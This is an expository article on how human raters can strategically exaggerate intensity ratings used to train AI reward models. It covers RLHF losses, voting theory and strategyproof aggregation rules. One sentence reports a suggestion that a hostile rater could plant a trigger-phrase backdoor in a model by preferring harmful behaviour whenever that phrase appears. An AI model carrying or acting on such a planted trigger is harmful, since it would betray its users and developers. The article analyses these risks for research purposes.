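# Strategic exaggeration in the intensity ratings that train AI models

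## How intensity ratings train a model

AI developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. They show a person, called a *rater*, two answers to the same request and ask which is better, and some developers also ask how much better. An *intensity rating* is a report of how much better one answer is than another, or of how good or bad a single answer is. Developers combine the reports of many raters into one result using an *aggregation rule*, such as a sum, mean or median. If the rule adds or averages, a rater who cares how the finished model behaves may gain influence through *strategic exaggeration*, which means reporting a stronger preference than the rater holds, much as one skating judge can drag down an average by giving a zero.

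### From a choice to a trained model

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts a score for any answer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

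Developers use a reward model because tuning needs far more scores than people can supply, even when preferences are collected on a large scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons for its chatbot. A rating therefore affects the finished model only indirectly, by slightly shifting the reward model, which then scores answers that no rater has seen.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

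P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. During training the developer adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each pair it is

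loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which shrinks as the score of the chosen answer rises above the score of the rejected one.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only which answer each rater preferred. It can still produce large and small gaps, because if 95 raters in 100 pick A, the best-fitting gap is about 3. But that gap measures how widely people agree, not how much they care. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give two comparisons that nearly everyone would decide the same way. In the first, the only difference is that one answer has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements the same size. Real datasets usually can't even show how widely people agree, because they hold only one comparison for each pair.

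### How strength enters

*Ordinal feedback* records only which option is better. *Cardinal feedback* also records by how much, and developers have several ways of asking for it.

Graded labels are the most common kind of intensity rating. Raters for *Llama 2* chose an answer and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. Other developers have raters score each answer separately, from 1 to 5 or out of 100. Raters can also use a slider. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people moved a bar to show how strongly they preferred an answer. It also warns that people often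 have no clear idea how to score an answer's success, and that raters agree less on scores than on plain choices.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and gathered over 25,000 such amounts. In one high-value example (6.34), one answer explained data structures and the other was just a spreadsheet error. In a low-value example (0.13), both answers were accurate and one was just more formal. Raters reported that naming an amount added about 6 to 10% to the time per item.

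Some researchers estimate the strength of a preference without asking raters to rate it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, infer it from how quickly a rater answered or how much several raters agreed. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers it from judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates it from the preference data. These methods give raters no intensity scale on which to exaggerate.

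Once developers have a strength, they must put it into the loss. Meta published one way with *Llama 2*, the margin loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Each grade has a fixed margin m, which is larger for higher grades. If the chosen answer in a pair already leads by 2 points, the loss with m = 0 is 0.13, and widening the gap would reduce it only slightly. With m = 3, the larger of Meta's two values for "significantly better", the loss on the same pair is 1.31 and the pressure to widen the gap is about six times as strong. That pressure falls back to its earlier level only when the lead reaches 5 points, because each unit of margin raises the target gap by one point.

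Meta compared both sets of margins with the plain loss, and measured how often the reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the rater:

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
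| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains were small. The margin also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, especially when the margin was large. This worried Meta's researchers because the last step of training can be sensitive to such shifts.

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024), moves m outside the logarithm and multiplies the plain loss by it. The value of m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as if it had been entered three times. In the paper's tests, this scaled loss reached 92.7% on a standard benchmark for reward models, against 91.5% for both the plain loss and the margin loss. Whitfill and Slocum go further by training the reward model to make the score gap equal the stated amount of money,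 penalising the squared error.

### Who still collects strengths

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin term because the improvements from it diminished as Meta's data grew.

NVIDIA continued with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which released over 40,000 comparisons rated on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The contractors Scale AI and Translated supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and three to five of them rated each pair. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. They trained their conventional reward models with the scaled loss. *RightDiff*, which appeared in November 2026, uses the dataset as one of four sources of comparisons for training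 a reward model. Other open datasets include MultiPref, which labels each preference as slight or clear, and Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay amounts.

Developers do not always use the strength ratings they collect. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes graded comparison scales as the most common way to gather preferences, but adds that Anthropic, in its early work with the eight-point scale, and other developers reduced the answers to a plain choice before training the reward model. In such a project, exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect on the reward model. Platforms open to the public often ask only for a choice. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 6,858 comparisons from Arena, a site where users put a request to two models whose names are hidden and vote for the result they prefer, and removed the ties.

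The largest closed developers publish little about what they do, and Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. So it is hard to say how many of today's models have learned from strengths of preference.

### Why developers want intensity

Suppose three raters compare answers A and B. Two mildly prefer A, with a strength of 1 each, and the third strongly prefers B, with a strength of 3. A wins the vote two to one, but its total benefit is 2 and B's is 3. B is therefore the better choice for maximizing *social welfare*, the sum or average of all raters' true benefits. This can't be determined from ordinal feedback, which would be the same if the third rater barely cared.

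Cardinal feedback can show how strongly the third rater prefers B, but whether that rater prevails depends on the training method. Suppose a developer enters the three reports as separate comparisons of one pair, and the reward model is free to fit that pair exactly. Under the plain loss, A ends up ahead by 0.69. Under the margin loss, with margins of 1, 1 and 3, A's lead grows to about 1.03. The scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.41, because the report for B has a weight of 3 and the two for A have a combined weight of 2. Squared error puts B ahead by a third of a point, the average of the reports. NVIDIA's procedure would discard the pair because the ratings are four points apart.

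The example assumes that one person's 3 means the same as another's, which nobody can check directly. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their own standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale, but it treats all raters as if they cared equally strongly overall.

Intensity is useful even when there is only one set of preferences to satisfy. Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's own preference as the target, and imagine one model that avoids a critical medical error on one request and another that is slightly more polished on two. The second model wins two comparisons out of three and is plainly the worse choice. (They also prove that no method restricted to ordinal data can always find the best model.)

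### What raters know and what they stand to gain

Raters can exaggerate to steer a model only if they know that their ratings train one. Some don't know this and see only two texts and a scale. Others know that their ratings train a model but not how, so they have a reason to lean towards the outcome they want but don't know whether "much better" counts for more than "slightly better". Raters who also know the aggregation rule can work out which rating would move the result furthest.

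How much raters know about the use of their answers depends partly on the wording of the task. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts asking raters which answer best fits company policy with asking them whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all. The second question more or less tells raters what their replies will do. Ordinary users often have to guess. Many chatbots occasionally show two answers and ask for a preference, and Lambert notes that whether the reply trains a future model or only helps to evaluate current ones depends on the application. NVIDIA published its procedure for HelpSteer2 in October 2024 and used much the same one for HelpSteer3, so a curious rater could in principle have looked up the rule.

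Knowledge matters little without a *stake*, which is whatever a rater gains or loses from the model's later behaviour, apart from pay for rating. A contractor who compares answers about Python code will probably never notice the effect of those ratings. Contractors have other reasons to misreport. Casper and colleagues point out that many earn a fixed sum per item, which gives them a reason to hurry, and in a project that drops under-performing raters it may be safest to answer as everyone else does. Neither incentive gives contractors a reason to choose extreme ratings to influence the model.

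Other raters are affected by how the model turns out, including regular users, political activists, and members of groups that the model will describe to millions of people. Casper and colleagues expect cost to push companies towards free data from users, which may be biased or even malicious. They also describe how a single hostile rater could plant harmful behaviour in the model by preferring it whenever a certain phrase appears, though they say it is unclear how feasible this is.

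Coyne distinguishes three roles a developer can give to raters. They can apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. In the first role, a rater's personal stake in the outcome is a nuisance, and the designers can overrule anyone who lets it show. In the third, that stake is much of the reason for consulting them, since people have a claim to be heard on what affects them. Developers who most want to give the public a say therefore invite exaggeration.

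The type of question also matters. Some questions ask about the rater's taste, such as "Which of these poems do you like more?", while others ask for a judgment of fact, such as "Which of these answers gives the correct dose?" The right answer to a question of taste depends only on the rater's own preference, so honest raters can disagree to any extent, and nobody else can show that a claimed strong preference was really a weak one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings do not express a preference at all. Questions about quality come close to judgments of fact when raters follow written guidelines. HelpSteer3 mostly uses questions of this second kind. Its raters followed detailed guidelines, and the organisers encouraged them to check claims on the internet.

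When raters report their tastes, the strength of a rating is how much the rater would benefit, and adding up benefits makes sense. When they judge fact or quality, strength is how large they think the difference is, or perhaps how confident they feel, and a wrong dose is still wrong if three raters are confident in it. Disagreement also means different things in the two cases. Coyne observes that checking raters against each other suits questions with a real answer, but not tasks where raters are there to represent the variety of the public's views. NVIDIA's practice of discarding the outlying rating is sensible if that rater has made a mistake. But if that rater is the one person the answer would hurt, the practice excludes the very person for whom intensity ratings seemed worth collecting.

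### Two standards of honesty

An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let t be a rater's true preference, s any other report the rater might make, and R the reports of everyone else, honest or not. If f gives the result and u the rater's benefit from it (including any payment), the condition is

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(s, R)) for every t, s and R.

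A majority vote between two answers meets this standard, because a rater who prefers A can never help A by voting for B. Adding up strengths does not meet it. In the example of the three raters, either of the two who mildly prefer A can make A win by 4 to 3 by reporting a 3 instead of a 1.

A *truthful equilibrium* requires less. Honesty has to be each rater's best choice only if the others are honest, so the condition above has to hold only when R consists of honest reports. Suppose a developer pays two raters a bonus whenever they pick the same answer. If each expects the other to be honest, and honest people usually agree about the pair in question, honesty is the best way to earn the bonus. But if one rater expects the other to pick the longer answer every time, without reading either, that rater's best choice is to pick the longer answer too.

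## Why exaggeration pays: the theory

In the three-rater example, a single inflated report changed the winner. How much exaggeration best serves a rater depends on how the developer uses the reports. The developer may use them to choose between two answers or to set a level, such as how blunt the model should be.

### Adding strengths to choose an answer

Suppose the scale runs up to 10, and T is A's lead over B in everyone else's reports. A rater who prefers A reports a strength of x, and A wins if T + x is above zero. Raising x can turn a defeat for A into a win, but never the reverse. So reporting 10 is at least as good as reporting any other number, whatever the others do. For a rater whose true strength is 1, it is better than reporting honestly whenever A trails by between 1 and 10 points in the others' reports.

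The other two raters can reason the same way. If all three report 10, A wins by 20 to 10. Every report is now the same size, so the intensity vote has become a majority vote. The raters get a total benefit of 2 when they could have had 3.

Much the same happens in a reward model that learns from strengths. The table extends the previous section's calculation to inflated reports, on a scale that ends at 3. It shows A's lead over B under each of the four losses (negative if B leads).

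| Loss | All three honest | One supporter of A reports 3 | Both supporters of A report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Margin | 1.03 | 2.02 | 3.00 |
| Scaled | −0.41 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Squared error | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Under the scaled loss and squared error, one inflated report is enough to put A ahead. Once everyone reports 3, the scaled loss produces the same lead as the plain loss, so the developer gains nothing by asking for strengths. The third rater can't exaggerate in response, because their honest rating of 3 is already the top of the scale. Raters with mild preferences have the most room to exaggerate, even though intensity ratings were supposed to give their reports less weight.

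### More than two options

When raters score three or more options, they must also decide how to score the ones in the middle. Voting theorists call this range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate within a fixed range and the candidate with the highest total wins. A strategic voter still gives the favourite the top score and the least-liked candidate the bottom one. The best score for a candidate in between is less obvious.

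Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, asked whether it is useful to let strategic voters express nuanced opinions. They call a ballot extremal if it differs from an abstention and no mixture of other ballots could replace it. On a scale from 0 to 10, a score of 5 is an even mixture of 0 and 10, so the extremal ballots contain only 0s and 10s. Apart from the size of the numbers, these are the ballots of approval voting, in which a voter approves or disapproves of each candidate. Nuñez and Laslier prove that two additive rules with the same extremal ballots, up to a rescaling, are strategically equivalent in large elections. A scale with a hundred grades therefore leads strategic voters in such elections to the same possible outcomes as a scale with two.

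Each extra point for the middle candidate makes that candidate slightly more likely to beat the worst one, but also slightly more likely to beat the favourite. In a large electorate, both chances grow almost in proportion to the points. So if the first point is worth giving, the tenth is too, and otherwise the best score is 0.

In a small group, the chances change in jumps, and the result no longer holds. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C, and only two other raters take part. Those two may have given A, B and C totals of 10, 15 and 0, or totals of 0, 13 and 15. By scoring A at 10, B at 4 and C at 0, the rater elects A in the first situation (20 to 19) and B in the second (17 to 15), the best available result each time. Raising B's score to 10 would make B win in the first situation, and lowering it to 0 would make C win in the second. So a moderate score can be the best strategy.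 This does little to help developers, though. *Overstating* (2010), an earlier working paper by the same authors, finds that in small elections extra grades hardly change which candidates can win. And most preference data compares only two answers at a time, so there is no middle option to score moderately.

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) used simulated elections to estimate how often exaggeration could change a result. Each election began with honest scores. The program then checked whether the voters who preferred another candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their scores. With 99 voters, three candidates and random political positions, they could do so under range voting in 44 to 59% of elections, depending on how many issues divided the voters. The paper also used real opinions from American surveys between 1968 and 2008, in which people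 rated politicians from 0 to 100. In elections based on these ratings, voters could change the result under range voting 59% of the time with three candidates and 93% with six. Under instant-runoff voting, where voters rank the candidates and the weakest drop out one by one, they could do so 3% of the time with three candidates and 22% with six.

In practically every case where voters could overturn a range vote, they could do it by giving their candidate the top score and the bottom score to the candidate who would have won under honest voting. But these figures are for whole groups acting together while everyone else stays honest, and they measure how often a group could change the result, not how often people would try. They also leave out the plainest kind of exaggeration, because Green-Armytage stretched each voter's honest scores to fill the whole range. A voter who barely cared about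 the election therefore already counted as much as one who cared a great deal.

### Averaging ratings to set a level

Suppose ten raters say how blunt a model should be, on a scale from −10 to 10, and the developer uses the average. One rater wants a level of 2, and the other nine reports add up to 9. If that rater honestly reports 2, the average is 1.1, but reporting 10 raises it to 1.9, which is closer to what the rater wants.

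The best report is easy to derive. If the others' reports add up to S and the rater wants the level t, a report of x produces (S + x)/10. Setting this equal to t gives

x = 10t − S,

or the nearest end of the scale if x falls outside it. Here x is 20 − 9 = 11, so the rater reports 10. If the others had added up to 15, the best report would have been 5 and the rater would have got exactly 2.

The other nine can do this calculation too. Suppose six of them want 3 and three want −3, so their honest ratings total 9. The six find the average too low and report 10, while the three find it too high and report −10. The nine reports now total 30, so the tenth rater, who still wants 2, does best to report 20 − 30 = −10. The average is then 2, and no rater can get an average they prefer by changing only their own report. The tenth rater has moved from one end of the scale to the other because the others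 changed their reports. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell this rater from the three who want −3.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, show that this is the general pattern. They assume that each voter has one favourite level and likes the result less the further it is from that level. In equilibrium, voters whose favourite is above the result vote for the top of the scale, and those whose favourite is below it vote for the bottom. Only a voter whose favourite equals the result can have a reason to vote for anything in between. The equilibrium result is unique, and no group can make all its members better off by changing its votes together.

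They also give a formula for it. With ten equal voters on the scale above, add nine fixed numbers (−8, −6 and so on up to 8) to the ten favourite levels, and take the median of all nineteen. In the example this gives 2. So strategic voters turn an average into a kind of median, even though the developer chose the average in order to take account of how far apart people are. (If the developer took the median of the reports directly, a rater already above it could not raise it by going higher.)

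How much harm does this do? If each rater's loss grows with the square of the distance from their favourite level, the honest average is the level that maximises social welfare, so it makes a natural benchmark. Renault and Trannoy put the scale between 0 and 1 and let the number of voters grow large. The result then settles at the level y where the share of voters who want more than y is itself equal to y. If m is the honest average, they prove that

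1 − √(1 − m) ≤ y ≤ √m.

If honest ratings would average 0.5, strategic ratings must average between about 0.29 and 0.71, while the median could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. When opinion is central on average, averaging therefore guarantees some compromise even if the ratings are manipulated.

The guarantee is less useful when opinion leans to one side. In one of their examples, 60% of voters have favourites spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% all want 0.4. Honest votes would average 0.28, with a median of about 0.33, but strategic voting raises the average to 0.4. This happens because voters who want 0.4 can pull the average up by reporting 1, while those who want less can report no lower than 0.

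### Biased judgments of fact

These raters were reporting tastes. Similar incentives arise when people report facts but would like the decision to lean one way. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, describe a faculty committee that is deciding how hard to pursue a job candidate. One member looks into the candidate's research, another looks into teaching, and so on. Each gives a score, and the chair averages the scores mechanically. All the members agree that the decision should follow the true average, but each would like it to be higher or lower by some amount k, and everyone knows everyone else's k. With n members, the best amount to add to one's true score is

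n × k − (the total amount the others are expected to add).

The first term is ordinary exaggeration, multiplied by n because each score makes up only one nth of the average. The second is what Rausser and colleagues call counter-exaggeration, which cancels the other members' distortions. In a committee of two, with k = 1 and k = −1, the first member adds 2, the second responds by subtracting 4, the first then adds 6, and the second subtracts 8. This escalation can stop only at the ends of the scale. In equilibrium, all members except at most one would like to give a score beyond an end of the scale for some of their possible true scores.

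Information is lost only at the ends of the scale. If a member always adds 3, the others can correct for it, but when several different true scores are all reported as 10, nobody can recover them. Rausser and colleagues show that banning extreme scores is a mistake in the symmetric committees they study. Making the scale narrower than the range of true scores destroys more information. Making it wider than that range changes nothing, because members shift their reports by as much as the scale has grown.

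The problem gets worse as the number of raters grows. To raise the average of 1,000 scores by 0.1, one rater has to add 100 to their own score. Rausser and colleagues assume that no member's bias exceeds 1/(4n) of the range of true scores, which for 1,000 people is 0.025%, so that every member's report is still informative. Within that limit, they find that adding a biased member still improves the decision if that member investigates an aspect nobody else has looked at. But the biases in a large pool of raters with ordinary political or commercial leanings would far exceed the limit.

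### Plain choices can carry exaggeration too

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking raters only which answer is better may not avoid this problem, because people do not choose with perfect consistency. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters pick their preferred answer more often when the preference is stronger (73% of the time at a strength of 1, 95% at 3), so a developer can infer the strength from how often they pick it over many comparisons.

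Suppose the three raters each judge many pairs that differ in the same way as A and B, and choose with their natural inconsistency. Answers like A then win 50.3% of the choices. If one of A's supporters starts to pick A every time, the figure rises to 59.3%. If all three always pick their own side, it is 66.7%, which again reflects only how many raters favour each side. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model of training, the finished chatbot gives each kind of answer about as often as the raters picked it, so its behaviour shifts in the same way.

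Their general result concerns a rater who behaves as if every preference were ν times as strong as it is. Let g be the rater's true gap in benefit between the two answers to a question, and λ the rater's share of all the labels. The benefit that the rater gets from their own labels is

λ × the average of g(σ(νg) − ½) over all questions.

As ν rises, the benefit changes at a rate of λ times the average of g²σ′(νg), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Because g² is never negative and σ′ is always positive, the benefit keeps growing. Any ν above 1 is therefore better than honesty, and there is no best report because a larger ν is always better.

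The proof assumes that each rater's benefit is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of the answers. It also assumes that the training questions have the same mix as those the model receives in use, and that each rater's share of the labels is the same on every question. If training also changes how the model represents answers, or if the list omits something people care about, the result holds only approximately. The finished model must also choose answers with the probabilities that the reward model implies. If a developer pushes the model hard towards the highest score, it comes closer to always choosing the top-scoring answer, in which case exaggeration matters only if it changes which answer scores highest.

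Whether this behaviour counts as exaggeration is also debatable. A rater who is asked which answer is better and always picks the slightly better one has not lied. In the theorem, an honest rater mistakenly picks the worse answer at the natural rate, so a rater could "exaggerate" just by paying attention. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that if raters are perfectly consistent, training on plain choices is strategyproof, for the same reason that a majority vote is. But a developer can learn the strength of preferences from plain choices only if raters are inconsistent, and a rater with a stake in the model has a reason to become consistent.

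### One rater among thousands

An obvious objection is that a single rater has almost no influence. If bluntness were rated by 6,400 people, roughly the number who worked on HelpSteer3, moving one report from 2 to 10 would raise the average by about 0.001. If each person supplied an equal share of plain choices, a rater with a strength of 1 who began to pick A every time would make the model about 0.004 percentage points more likely to answer that way. Nobody would notice either change when using the model.

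The gain is indeed small, but it is still positive. In the formula of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a smaller λ shrinks the benefit of exaggerating without changing its sign. In the averaging example, more raters make the best report more extreme, because each rater has to exaggerate more to move the average. Voting theorists routinely reason from such small chances. In *Voting as communicating*, McMurray (2017) notes that much of the literature considers it a hallmark of rationality to focus on the rare case in which one vote decides the outcome.

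A tiny gain is worth pursuing only if the effort and risk are smaller still. In an election, the trip to the polling station can easily outweigh the gain from voting. But a rater is already looking at the question, and choosing "much better" takes the same single click as "slightly better". Exaggeration can hurt the rater if the developer discards unusual ratings or drops the people who give them. Otherwise, a self-interested rater with even a slight stake has a reason to exaggerate and no selfish reason not to.

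The gain also looks larger to a rater who cares about other people. McMurray (2022), in *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections*, notes that large elections amplify even slight altruism, because each vote is less likely to matter but affects more people if it does. A chatbot can have far more users than raters. If 100 million people each asked the question once, 0.004 percentage points would change about 4,000 answers. A rater convinced that those changes would be better for the users could exaggerate out of kindness.

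So if raters are honest, the reason must be something other than their interest in the result. They may not know how the developer uses the ratings, or they may treat the scale like any other review form out of habit. They may also simply want to express their opinion. According to theories of expressive voting, people vote largely for the satisfaction of saying what they think, because one vote almost never decides anything. A rater with this motive has no interest in strategy but may still be inaccurate, choosing "much worse" just because it is satisfying to condemn an answer. In that case, having little influence would encourage extreme ratings.

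Theories of ethical voting assume that people follow the rule that would work best if everyone like them followed it. One person's small influence then no longer matters, because each rater considers what the whole group should do. The effect on honesty depends on who belongs to the group. If the two supporters of A think only of each other, the best rule is for both to report 10, which gives them the answer they want. If they also count the third rater, they should compare the results when everyone exaggerates with the results when everyone is honest. Honesty gives the higher total benefit, 3 against 2, but B then wins, so following the rule means that both supporters of A accept the answer they like less.

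## What rules without payments can achieve

A developer who can't count on raters not to exaggerate could look for a rule under which exaggerating never benefits a rater. Such rules exist even if the developer neither pays nor charges raters, but they can make very little use of intensity.

### Two answers

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a rule can use the ratings to set the chance that the model gives answer A and not B. Let p be that chance, and let g be how much better A is for a particular rater. Compared with always getting B, the rater expects a benefit of

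g × p.

If g is positive, the rater wants p as high as possible, whether g is 0.1 or 10. If "much better" led to a higher p than "slightly better", everyone who preferred A would choose "much better". So a strategyproof rule must give both reports the same p. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) show in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that this holds for two options without further assumptions.

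Requiring only that honesty be an equilibrium does not help, because the same argument applies when p is the chance that the rater expects if everyone else is honest. A developer who decides each pair of answers separately must therefore either ignore the intensity ratings or give raters a reason to exaggerate.

### Three or more answers

A rule that picks one answer without using chance can prevent exaggeration only if it ignores how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, however many answers there are. If two reports ranked the answers in the same order but led to different results, a rater with that ranking would always give the report that led to the better result, even if it misstated the strength of their preferences.

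Rankings can be manipulated too. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known impossibility theorem about strategic voting. It applies when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. In the version given by Lederer (2025), *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance either always picks one fixed voter's favourite or has some options it can never choose.

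In a case with two raters and answers X, Y and Z, rater 2's report is fixed, with X as the favourite. The answers that rater 1 could bring about by some report form what Wojtowicz and colleagues call a menu. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each rater their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports.

X must be on rater 1's menu, because the rule should choose X if both raters rank it first. Suppose Y is also on the menu but Z is not. If rater 1 ranks the answers Z, Y, X, the rule picks Y. But if rater 2's true ranking is X, Z, Y, rater 2 prefers Z to Y and can get it by falsely ranking Z first, because both raters then rank Z first. So a strategyproof rule cannot offer this menu. Similar arguments rule out every other partial menu. Either rater 1 can only get X, which makes rater 2 a dictator, or rater 1 can get any answer, which makes rater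 1 the dictator.

The argument depends on raters being free to hold any ranking. If nobody could plausibly rank Z first, rater 2 could not pretend to.

### Leaving the result to chance

Chance gives intensity a role that it does not have between two answers. A rater may have to weigh a good chance of a middling answer against a gamble between the best and the worst, and which is better depends on how good the middling answer is. Ehlers and colleagues give a rule for one rater that exploits this. Set the rater's benefit from the worst answer at 0 and from the best at 1. If the rater reports that the middle answer is worth s, the rule uses these chances:

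- best answer: ½ − s²/4
- middle answer: s/2
- worst answer: ½ − s/2 + s²/4

Suppose the middle answer is really worth 0.5.

| Reported value of the middle answer | Chance of best | Chance of middle | Chance of worst | Rater's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 5.0% | 45.3% | 0.523 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 43.8% | 25.0% | 31.3% | 0.563 |
| 0.9 | 29.8% | 45.0% | 25.3% | 0.523 |

A higher report makes the middle answer more likely but the best one less likely. If the true value is t, reporting s lowers the rater's expected utility by (t − s)²/4. The rule therefore uses intensity and is strategyproof, since an honest report is always best for the rater.

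It also gives the rater's least-liked answer at least a quarter of the time, which no developer would accept. A reasonable minimum is *unanimity*, which requires the model to give an answer for certain if it is every rater's favourite. In 1980 Aanund Hylland proved that, with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are *random dictatorships*, which ignore intensity and give the favourite answer of one rater, picked by lottery with chances fixed in advance.

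Hylland never published the proof, but Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler one in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They begin with two raters whose favourites are A and B. Suppose the second rater likes A almost as much as B, and likes everything else much less. This rater could make A certain by claiming it as their favourite. Honesty has to serve them about as well, so the rule can leave almost no chance for any third answer. With only A and B left, each rater wants their own favourite to be as likely as possible, so the earlier argument about two answers applies and strength cannot affect the split. The rest of the proof extends the same split to all other favourites and strengths.

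The theorem depends heavily on unanimity and on the possibility that raters are nearly indifferent between options. Dutta and colleagues construct an exception for raters whose preferences always have at least some minimum strength. As that minimum shrinks towards zero, the rules this exception allows approach random dictatorship. Coarse rating scales do not create such a minimum, because they limit only what raters can report, and raters can still be nearly indifferent.

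Random dictatorship can be fair, in that everyone has an equal chance, but it is bad at finding compromises. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks that second choice. If each voter values their favourite at 10, the shared second choice at 9 and everything else at 0, the compromise would give everyone 9, while random dictatorship gives each voter an average of 0.01.

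Lederer studies rules under which honesty has to be best only for voters with certain strengths of preference. One such rule picks an option for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses a random dictatorship. Voters can't gain by lying under this rule if their favourite beats their second choice by at least k times as much as the second choice beats the worst. With k = 2, and the worst option at 0 and the best at 10, the second choice can be worth at most 3.3. A voter who values the second choice more than that might falsely rank it first to make it certain to win. Lederer also proves that if honesty has to be best for voters who are almost indifferent between their top two options, no rule can be much more decisive than random dictatorship unless it sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less than some other.

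### Rules that change smoothly

Ehlers and colleagues drop unanimity and instead require continuity, meaning that a small change in a rater's report should cause only a small change in the chances of each outcome. (A later version appeared in a journal as *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms* (2020).) Their two results remove different kinds of intensity.

One limit is that these rules cannot give more influence to a rater for whom everything matters ten times as much. If all of a rater's benefits become ten times as large, the rater still prefers the same gambles and so wants the same item from the menu. A strategyproof rule can treat the two cases differently only by breaking ties between items that the rater likes equally, and continuity excludes even that.

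The same holds for a truthful equilibrium if the probabilities a rater expects vary continuously with the rater's report. Ehlers and colleagues use this to show that, under mild assumptions about what raters believe of one another, truthful reporting is not even an equilibrium when the rule chooses the option with the highest total benefit.

The other result also removes relative intensity, such as how close the middle answer comes to the best. It requires the rule to be *uniformly* continuous, which means that a change of a given size in a report has a limited effect, with the same limit everywhere on the scale. Suppose two raters have the same ranking, but one values the middle answer at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. If all their benefits shrink by a factor of a million, the two raters become almost identical because every benefit is close to zero, so a uniformly continuous rule must give them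 almost the same chances. But shrinking all of a rater's benefits does not change the chances that rater gets, so the rule must have treated the original raters alike too.

This assumption is harder to defend. The rule in the table violates it, because two raters who are nearly indifferent between the options can get very different chances. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) calls the property strong. If a developer rescales everyone's ratings to fill the same range, as the table does, no reports are near zero, so there is little reason to require smoothness there. Hylland's theorem is the more serious obstacle for rules that use chance, because few developers would give up unanimity.

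### The median of a single level

Strategyproof rules do better when the rankings raters can hold are restricted. For a question such as how blunt a model should be, it is reasonable to assume, as Renault and Trannoy did, that each rater wants the result as close as possible to one favourite level. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that taking the median of the raters' favourite levels is strategyproof under this assumption.

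In the earlier example with ten raters, six want a level of 3, three want −3 and one wants 2, so the median is 3. The three who want −3 gain nothing by reporting −10, because their reports are already below the median and lowering them further does not change it. The rater who wants 2 cannot lower the median either. Reporting a number above 3 could only raise the median, which none of these four raters wants.

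With an even number of raters, the developer has to choose in advance which of the two middle reports to use. The usual practice of averaging them lets raters gain by exaggerating again. If the middle reports are 2 and 4, the result is 3, and the rater who wants 4 can get it by reporting 6 instead, as long as no other report lies between 4 and 6.

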